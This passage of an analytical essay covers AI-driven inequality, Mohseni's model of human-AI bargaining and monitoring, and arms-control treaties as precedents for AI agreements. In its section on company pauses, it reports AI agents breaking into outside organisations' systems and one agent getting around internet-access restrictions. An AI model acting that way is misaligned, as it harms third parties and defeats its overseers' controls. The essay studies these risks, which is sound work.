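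This disagreement matters a great deal to the workers in the table, whose share of total income was originally 72 per cent. If their share falls to 20 per cent while total income rises tenfold, each worker earns 22, nearly three times as much as before. With that growth, they lose only if their share falls below 7.2 per cent. But if total income has only doubled when their share reaches 20 per cent, each earns 4.4, little more than half as much as before. At that share, total income must reach 3.6 times its original level for workers to earn what they did at the start, which takes 37 years at 3.5 per cent growth a year. Workers could therefore be worse off for decades even if Albrecht is right about the end point.

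In their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Drago and Laine extend the argument to politics. Governments that live on oil revenue often invest little in their people, though Norway is an exception. Drago and Laine warn that AI could give governments and companies a similar incentive to invest little in people. Some readers objected that the scenario is implausible, or that the usual account of oil states is wrong. The response was that the series describes a general concern about the balance of power, which could arise in many scenarios.

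Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive because people can hold power by being able to destroy things as well as by being needed to produce them. AI might let many people cause great damage, and governments would then have to take them seriously. This is an uncomfortable basis for democracy, and the defences Drexler wants, which would make such damage impossible, would also remove this leverage if they worked.

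### Serving the operator or serving everyone

Even if everyone had a loyal AI delegate, an agreement could still harm people outside it. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes between direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, and social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone it affects.

In one example, Ted wants a fair system for screening job applications, so he removes race from the data. The system infers race from names and addresses, and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment, because the system doesn't do what Ted wants. In another, Mark's system for recommending posts keeps people on his social network, as he wants, but it also makes politics more polarised. He leaves it running, so social alignment fails.

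Better delegates would solve Ted's problem but not Mark's. In Krier's factory example, the delegates might all serve their owners perfectly and still agree to send the smoke to a town where nobody has a delegate. Similarly, an economy could reach the table's uncompensated outcome even if every AI obeyed its owner.

Social alignment requires somebody to decide whose interests count and how to weigh them. Korinek and Balwit think the ideal version is unattainable, but that societies can agree that some outcomes are better than others and use laws, social norms, markets and technical design to promote the better ones. People still need enough political influence for these measures to reflect their interests.

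### When the stronger side no longer needs the weaker

In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) asks whether trade could protect humanity if AI became the stronger party. In biology, mutualism is a relationship between species that benefits both. In Mohseni's model, humans and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI is fully productive only if humans get enough to keep their labour and institutions going. Without human help, it can produce a fraction θ of what it could with help.

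Suppose AI makes resources five times as productive in human hands. Under the paper's formula, humans then need one fifth of all resources to be as well off as before AI. Suppose also that one tenth is enough to keep human labour and institutions going, and that the AI could produce 100 with human help and 50 without. Even if the AI cares nothing for people, it will trade up to half of the resources for their help, because the other half still produces 50 with that help. Any human share between a fifth and a half leaves both sides better off.

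If the AI could produce 90 alone, however, it would give up at most a tenth, and no deal would restore humans to their former position. Making the AI a thousand times more productive wouldn't change this, because it would then get 100,000 with a deal that gave humans nothing and 90,000 without a deal. In general, trade can leave both sides better off only if θ is less than 1 − m, where m is the larger of the share humans need to regain their old welfare and the share that keeps their labour and institutions going.

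An AI that bargained hard could leave humans worse off even while it still needed them. In the first case, an AI with all the bargaining power would offer only the tenth that keeps people working. Humans would accept this deal, which would leave them with only 62 per cent of their former welfare, if a breakdown would leave them with half.

Humans could also gain leverage from being able to do damage. If the AI needed no human help, humans would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of its output to secure the fifth they need. Being able to destroy 30 would be enough if the AI could produce 100, but not if it could produce 1,000.

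Otherwise, humans have to rely on the AI caring about them. Suppose the AI gives human welfare a weight of α and its own goal a weight of 1 − α. For an AI that needs nobody and has all the bargaining power, α must be greater than

κ / (κ + v),

where κ is the AI's output per unit of resources and v is what a little more is worth to humans when they have just regained their old welfare. In the example v is about 1.84, so α must be at least 35 per cent if κ is 1, 84 per cent if κ is 10 and 98 per cent if κ is 100. These percentages depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. In any fixed units, though, the requirement approaches 100 per cent if extra resources become ever more valuable to the AI compared with what they are worth to people.

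Competition among AI systems may also eliminate care for people. Suppose caring systems leave a fifth of their resources to people, while selfish ones keep everything and so grow faster. If monitors catch half of the selfish systems and take 30 per cent of their resources, the average loss is 15 per cent. That is less than the fifth that caring systems give up, so selfish systems still spread. Taking 60 per cent would stop them. But if the monitors come from the same population, selfishness spreads among them too. In that case, even with the 60 per cent penalty, selfish systems win once they make up more than a third of the population.

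Mohseni concludes that trade alone cannot replace alignment. Two cases from outside AI illustrate this. The single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondrion after gaining another way to do the mitochondrion's work, and most of America's horses and mules disappeared once farmers had tractors and motor vehicles.

The conclusion depends on several assumptions about AI. People may keep finding new tasks that AI needs them to do. The economics writer Noah Smith argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything, because the supply of AI is limited. Mohseni replies that their help must also be worth more than the share they need. An AI with limited wants might have no reason to take what people own. If people's productivity with resources grew as fast as the AI's capability, the value of α needed in the example would stay at 35 per cent.

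The model also assumes that when bargaining fails, the AI can use all the resources without paying for them. People and companies now own those resources, and laws protect their ownership. Mohseni argues that such laws last only while the AI would lose a lot by breaking them, or while whoever enforces them cares about people. This is plausible, but it makes the result depend more on whether property rights last than on trade.

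If AI remains a tool, the people who control it are the stronger party, and α measures how much they care about everyone else. This version of the argument requires only that a small group can do without most people's work.

### Four ways to include people who cannot bargain

| Arrangement | Who has to agree | What keeps the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes and transfers | National legislatures, and enough countries to stop owners moving their capital | Elections, tax authorities and penalties for tax havens |
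| Shared ownership | Owners who give up shares, or taxpayers who buy them | Property law, which protects rich owners too |
| Windfall commitments | A firm's directors and shareholders | A contract that beneficiaries can enforce in court |
| Rights that nobody can sell | Those who write and ratify a constitution | Courts, elections and officials who refuse unlawful orders |

Trammell and Patel favour a highly progressive worldwide tax on capital. No country could easily impose it alone. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and when one raises its tax, she puts all her new investment in the other. With returns of 5 per cent a year, it takes most of a decade before she has twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other, but with returns of 100 per cent it takes less than a year. The country that attracts the most capital might also soon be too powerful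 for the others to punish.

Albrecht adds that even a worldwide tax can't make people save. If people invest less, workers have fewer machines to work with and their wages fall. In the standard model he uses, even giving workers all the revenue wouldn't fully make up for the lost wages. The objection wouldn't apply if labour became worthless, because there would be no wages to reduce, but it matters during the transition.

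Land is a better target, because taxing it doesn't reduce the amount of land or drive it abroad. Land and other natural resources earn about 5 per cent of world income, which Trammell and Patel consider too little to control inequality, but it could be enough to prevent losses. In the table's society, 5 per cent of the new total would be 500, and compensating the workers costs 360. A 72 per cent tax on the 500 would cover that, provided officials could separate the value of land from the value of what people had built on it. People in other countries would still need payments from their own governments or foreign ones.

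Shared ownership would make Ammann's answer work for more people, because everyone would own something that grows with the economy. Trammell and Patel also think that power would stay widely spread only if capital itself were redistributed. But people might sell their shares and leave their children with nothing, so Trammell and Patel suggest that governments may have to limit how quickly people can spend their capital. Small investors would also need ways to pool their money and invest in private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent.

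A public fund avoids the problem of people selling their shares, but leaves them dependent on the government that runs it. Alaska's constitution protects the capital in the state's oil fund but not the yearly dividend to residents, and in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half.

A windfall commitment is a firm's promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. It is cheap to make while such profits are unlikely. Suppose a firm thinks it has a 1 per cent chance of earning $1 trillion a year, and promises to give away a fifth of any profit above $500 billion. The gift would be $100 billion a year, but its expected cost is only $1 billion a year. If the windfall arrives, the firm will have a strong incentive to move its profits to another company or challenge the contract in court. It may also be more powerful by then than the government that is supposed to enforce the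 contract.

Rights that people can't sell protect them from trades that look good individually but harm them collectively. Suppose 100 voters each think their own vote is very unlikely to matter, and 51 of them sell their votes for 10 each. The buyer can then impose a tax of 50 on everyone. Each seller gained from her own sale, but all of them are worse off than if nobody could sell. The same reasoning could justify a guaranteed income that people can't sell or use as security for a loan.

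Owners may have a selfish reason to agree to one of these arrangements early. In the table's society, workers who expect their incomes to fall to 4 will vote to stop automation if they still can, leaving the owners at 28 instead of 928. A credible promise of compensation would benefit both sides. Mohseni proves a similar result for humans and AI, and recommends making binding commitments while people can still stop the transition. Once they can't, they have nothing to offer in return.

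### Concentration of power

All four arrangements depend on governments remaining willing to enforce them. Trammell and Patel warn that a ruling elite with a robotic army could suppress a revolution without needing popular support. In such a state, officials could no longer protect a constitution by refusing unlawful orders.

Control over something that AI needs would protect only the people who had it. Mohseni shows that if several identical groups can each supply a necessary input, they bid the price down until none of them gains anything. A single group that controlled the input could charge much more. In one of Mohseni's calculated examples, a small elite controls the AI's computing supply and stays better off than before AI until the AI is almost independent, even if the AI doesn't care about people. Everyone else reaches a point much earlier where they stay better off only if the AI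 cares a great deal about them. Average human welfare could therefore rise while most people became worse off.

Concentrated power also reduces the opportunities for moral trade. If only a few people control resources, many moral views will have nobody who can bargain for them. Forethought adds that spreading power more widely may not be enough, since a majority could ban something that matters a lot to a minority. In the earlier galaxies example, a majority could forbid the minority's projects even in places the majority didn't want to use. Minorities would therefore need rights that protect them from majorities as well as from rulers.

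### Future people, animals and AI systems

Future people can't vote or withhold their labour, and their position may weaken. Today a child born to poor parents can earn wages and save. If labour becomes worthless, her wealth will depend on how much her parents own, how many children they have and how much they pass on. Trammell and Patel point out that a family that spent its capital could almost never recover. Taxing large inheritances and giving every newborn some capital would help her, but people alive now would have to vote for it.

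Other groups may never be able to speak for themselves. Forethought notes that people have often overcome discrimination by protesting, striking and organising, but the roughly 200 million chickens that humans slaughter each day can do none of these. An AI delegate could speak for chickens, but somebody with power would have to appoint it and care about the result. A minority that cares about animals or digital minds could also secure protection for them through moral trade.

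Nobody knows whether AI systems will have interests that matter morally. If they do, comparing the future with the present is a poor way to judge how well people treat them, because most of them don't exist yet. An AI built next year has no income today to lose, so it can't end up worse off than it is now, however badly people treat it.

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. They intend this mainly to protect humans, by giving AI systems a reason to keep trading with people. These rights would also let AI systems bargain for themselves, but they wouldn't settle how much each system should get. An AI might copy itself a million times in an afternoon, and if every copy received the same share as a person, whoever made the most copies would get most of the total.

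## What agreements between rivals show

Rival states have tried to restrain dangerous technologies before. Their treaties differ in what each side stood to gain, whether anyone could detect cheating, and who compensated the losers, so comparing them offers a rough test of the conditions Drexler's argument depends on.

### Atomic energy in 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about nine. Its delegate to the United Nations, Bernard Baruch, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous part of the atomic industry, starting with the uranium mines. Once the controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had. The permanent members of the Security Council would have no veto over the punishment of a state that broke the rules.

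Both sides had a great deal to gain. *Atomic Audit*, a 1998 study edited by Stephen Schwartz, estimates that the United States alone spent $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996. The authority would also have developed atomic power, which many people then expected to be an enormous new source of wealth, and spread its plants among countries.

The two sides could not agree on who would go first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy them all within three months, then work out the controls. The United States would then have lost its monopoly before it could check what the Soviet Union was building. Both plans had a commitment problem, because the side that moved first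 would be exposed if the other stopped halfway. Neither side was willing to take that risk, even with the prospect of shared abundance.

In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb, and his spies had already given him much of the American design.

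### A ban that nobody checked

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Americans accepted such a weak text partly because they were giving up weapons they didn't want, and so needed no compensation. Richard Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and germs could have given poorer countries a cheap way to threaten it.

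The Soviet government apparently did want biological weapons. After signing the treaty, it built up a large secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some American scientists found this believable. Other governments had no confirmation of the violation until 1992, 13 years later, when Boris Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted that the military was responsible. Outside scientists who visited that year found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

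The lack of inspections may also have encouraged cheating by making it hard for either side to show that it was complying. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later defected to the United States, wrote in his memoir that he had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and saw no sign of a weapons programme. A defector's memoir isn't the best evidence, but doubts like his lead players to abandon cooperation in a stag hunt.

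States later spent six years negotiating a system of inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations while exposing the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. Inspectors of military AI would face the same difficulty.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

In the 1980s the Soviet Union had SS-20 missiles aimed at Western Europe, and the United States had Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could hit Soviet targets in about ten minutes. The short warning time made firing first in a crisis tempting. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres.

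By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty (1,846 Soviet and 846 American). The Soviet Union gave up more than twice as many without being paid for the difference, because it feared the American missiles more than it valued its own.

The treaty allowed inspections at short notice, and each side kept inspectors permanently outside one of the other's factories. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk, was still making a legal long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors therefore lived by its gate for 13 years and could measure large containers leaving the factory and X-ray some of them. This was an early form of structured transparency, because the inspectors could check for SS-20s without needing to see how the factory made its missiles.

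The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile, which American intelligence had detected without inspectors. Russia denied it and claimed that American missile-defence launchers in Europe also broke the treaty. After five years of complaints without result, the United States withdrew in August 2019. Sixteen days later it tested a missile of the kind the treaty had banned.

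America left the treaty both because Russia had violated it and because China had never joined. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific told Congress that about 95 per cent of China's land-based missiles would have broken the treaty if China had been a member. The agreement therefore failed partly because detecting the violation didn't lead to a penalty that changed Russia's mind, and partly because China had grown strong outside it. It had still kept a dangerous class of missiles out of Europe for most of three decades.

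### A treaty that paid countries to join

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that people once used in refrigerators and spray cans. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 began to phase them out.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reproduces a US government estimate from the time of the Montreal Protocol, which put the cost of compliance to the United States at $21 billion. The benefit would be about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and about $3.6 trillion if the other parties acted too. Because the United States stood to gain about 65 times its costs even if no other country complied, it was not in a prisoner's dilemma, which makes this the easiest of the four cases.

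Poorer countries saw things differently, because they had done little to cause the problem and their people were just beginning to buy refrigerators. If China and India had stayed out, they could have cancelled much of what everyone else achieved. The treaty gave poorer countries ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties agreed on a fund to pay the additional costs of switching to other chemicals. They set aside up to $240 million for the first three years, a third of it on condition that China and India joined, which both did by 1992.

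The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside. The economist Scott Barrett has argued that these restrictions were essential, because once most countries had joined, an outsider lost its suppliers and customers. In the earlier example of firms that automate too much, the seventh firm gained most by staying out of the agreement. Trade restrictions can remove that kind of gain. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Protocol.

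Some producers cheated, and atmospheric measurements revealed it. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Using stations in South Korea and Japan, other researchers traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell sharply. Detecting the emissions did not require on-site inspections, because the gas drifted to the stations. An AI training run releases nothing comparable, although a large one uses a lot of electricity.

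### What AI companies promised and what they did

A company gives up almost nothing by saying that AI should slow down. A binding commitment is different because someone else can enforce it. A company exercises restraint when it gives something up, whether or not it promised to.

In February 2026, Anthropic removed its unconditional promise, in place since 2023, to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. This is understandable, since a company that stops alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But the exception makes the promise weakest in a close race, when the race models predict the most danger. The original promise was also weak, because the company could cancel it.

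In July, employees in the industry published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Employees can embarrass their company or resign, but they can't commit it to anything.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. He asked for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for governments to cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and pledged to match that commitment. This was a real exchange between rivals, since each company would let outsiders see some of its work. But neither promised to slow down by any definite amount, and evaluators who can only report a danger can't stop a training run. A few days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that the industry as a whole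 didn't need to slow down.

AI companies have also shown some restraint in practice. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations, paused its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause after another of its agents got around restrictions on internet access. The Wall Street Journal then reported that the company was shelving a model it had planned to release in October.

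These pauses must have put the companies at some disadvantage in a close race, so the simplest race models, in which nobody ever stops, are wrong. But each pause followed a company's own accidents, and none resulted from a rival's agreement to stop as well. OpenAI's first pause was also short, and the company began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, six days after it restarted the postponed run. The companies decided for themselves when it was safe to resume, and most of the public evidence about what they paused comes from them.

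### The White House accord

On 29 September Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review their compliance. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The government and the companies met on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce how they will monitor their models by 31 December, including how they will keep the models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. They committed to minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, which leaves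 them room to miss the date.

None of these deadlines had passed when the companies met, so nobody could yet say whether they would comply. The auditors could make cheating easier to see, though each company will choose and pay its own. The published terms don't limit how fast the companies develop AI or how capable it may become, so a company could keep every promise without slowing down. No Chinese company has signed the accord.

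### Washington and Beijing

Trump supports some safeguards on AI but refuses to slow down. He opposes "anything to control or stifle" AI, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports, but has also said that "we have to watch it". After meeting Xi Jinping in November, he said that they both wanted regulations, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quotes him telling reporters the next day that the two countries could set up safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins" (*Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his preferred name for AI. If he believes that the winner takes everything, he values dominance very highly, and in the earlier calculations such a high value made cooperation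 possible only with very good detection.

His officials have nonetheless begun to talk to China. In September the two countries held what the Chinese commerce ministry called their first dialogue on AI under their trade talks, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024, but no regular series of meetings followed.

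At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical. The next exchange is due "by November 2026" in the American announcement and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one.

The channel is a modest idea, but it could matter. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese power company by accident, Beijing would need to know quickly that this wasn't an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government could assure the other of this. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asks what counts as an incident and who will staff each end of the line. A government that had launched an attack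 would also call it an accident, so a hotline works much better if the caller can send evidence, such as the agents' logs.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still setting up the channel. He also expected them to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at a summit in Shenzhen. Xi said that the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and always keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he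 considered this one of the main achievements of the trip.

That agreement is even weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention, which at least has a text. VOA notes that neither side included the agreement in a written statement after the talks. When Xi and Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing. The new agreement covers more weapons but is vaguer. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the governments still have to decide which actions are major and how much human involvement is enough, and they haven't explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

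Compliance would be hard to monitor even if the text were precise. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An officer who approves a hundred recommended strikes in ten minutes is formally involved, and an outside inspector could hardly tell him from one who considers each strike carefully. But neither government has much reason to want a machine that can start a war by itself, so both may keep this agreement without inspections.

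It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan, said that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. The leaders' meeting in Shenzhen doesn't seem to have replaced it, because five days later Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as due that month. By early December, neither government appears to have announced that the exchange had happened. They may have met without announcing it, since the first exchange took place inside trade talks. But if the two governments can't show that a scheduled meeting took place, they are far from being able to show that they have complied with a limit on AI.

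The rivalry has continued. On 16 November the United States restricted China's access to advanced chips in data centres abroad, and China objected. Bessent told CNBC that American companies needed to keep their lead to defend against dangerous Chinese models. The United States is withholding part of the gains from China for fear of strengthening it, whereas payments brought China into the Montreal Protocol. It has not offered China anything else in return for restraint. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

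Other countries also want to help set the rules for AI. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to agree common standards at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. He will need the approval of both China and the United States, which resists international regulation, according to a Politico report summarised in enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*. Countries with smaller AI industries could still form a pact that sets conditions for selling AI in their markets, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions, but nobody has published a text for one.

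### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the parties stood to gain | Could others see cheating? | Who received compensation? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | No nuclear arms race, shared atomic power | Yes, if states let the authority in | All members would have shared in atomic power | Rejected; Soviet bomb in 1949 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Fewer cheap weapons of mass death | Hardly | Nobody | Large secret Soviet programme |
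| INF Treaty | Less danger of a sudden attack | Yes, through inspectors until 2001 and intelligence afterwards | Nobody | 2,692 missiles destroyed; collapsed in 2019 |
| Montreal Protocol | Far fewer skin cancers | Yes, by measuring the air, though slowly | Poorer countries | Every UN member joined; ozone layer recovering |
| AI companies' pledges | Fewer accidents, less pressure to race | Partly, if evaluators get access | Nobody | One pledge withdrawn, one matched; some pauses after accidents |
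| White House accord | Public trust, safer models | Partly, through auditors the companies hire | Nobody | First deadlines at the end of 2026 |
| US–China talks on AI | Fewer crises caused by mistakes | No agreed method | Nobody | Statements and plans for a channel |

Between 1988 and 1991, Mikhail Gorbachev's government destroyed the Soviet missiles banned by the INF Treaty, which provided for inspections, while its scientists continued to develop biological weapons in violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which did not. The country and its leader were the same in both cases, so they can't explain the difference. Inspection could well explain it, but there are other possible explanations. Gorbachev badly wanted the American missiles gone, but he had nothing further to gain by giving up his biological weapons, because the United States had given up its own before the convention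 existed. He may also have had less control over his biologists than over his missile forces.

Compensation seems to matter most when a treaty depends on countries that would otherwise lose by joining. The INF Treaty worked without it because both governments preferred the result to the status quo. An AI agreement that required China to accept a permanent American lead would probably have to include substantial compensation.

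We can't estimate from four treaties how likely any of this is to work for AI. Even if only half of treaties with good detection lasted for decades, two such treaties would both last that long a quarter of the time by chance. The four treaties also differ in so many ways that even a clear pattern could have several causes.

Existing treaties are also a biased sample. In 1996 the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom pointed out that states mostly sign treaties requiring little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance may therefore show only that governments avoid promises they would find hard to keep. The Montreal Protocol partly fits this pattern, since its limits were worthwhile for the United States even if no other country adopted them. Slowing an AI race would require much more of states, as Baruch's plan would have.

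These cases show that great powers can reach agreements despite their competition. Bitter rivals have accepted intrusive inspections and destroyed weapons they had already built. But a large shared gain isn't enough to secure an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union had such a gain within reach in 1946, but they couldn't find a safe order for the steps it required.

None of the cases tests Drexler's central idea that a vastly larger total would make rivals less willing to fight over shares. Atomic power came closest to promising such a total, but it was far less abundant than its supporters had hoped. The gains from the other three treaties came mainly from avoiding harm.
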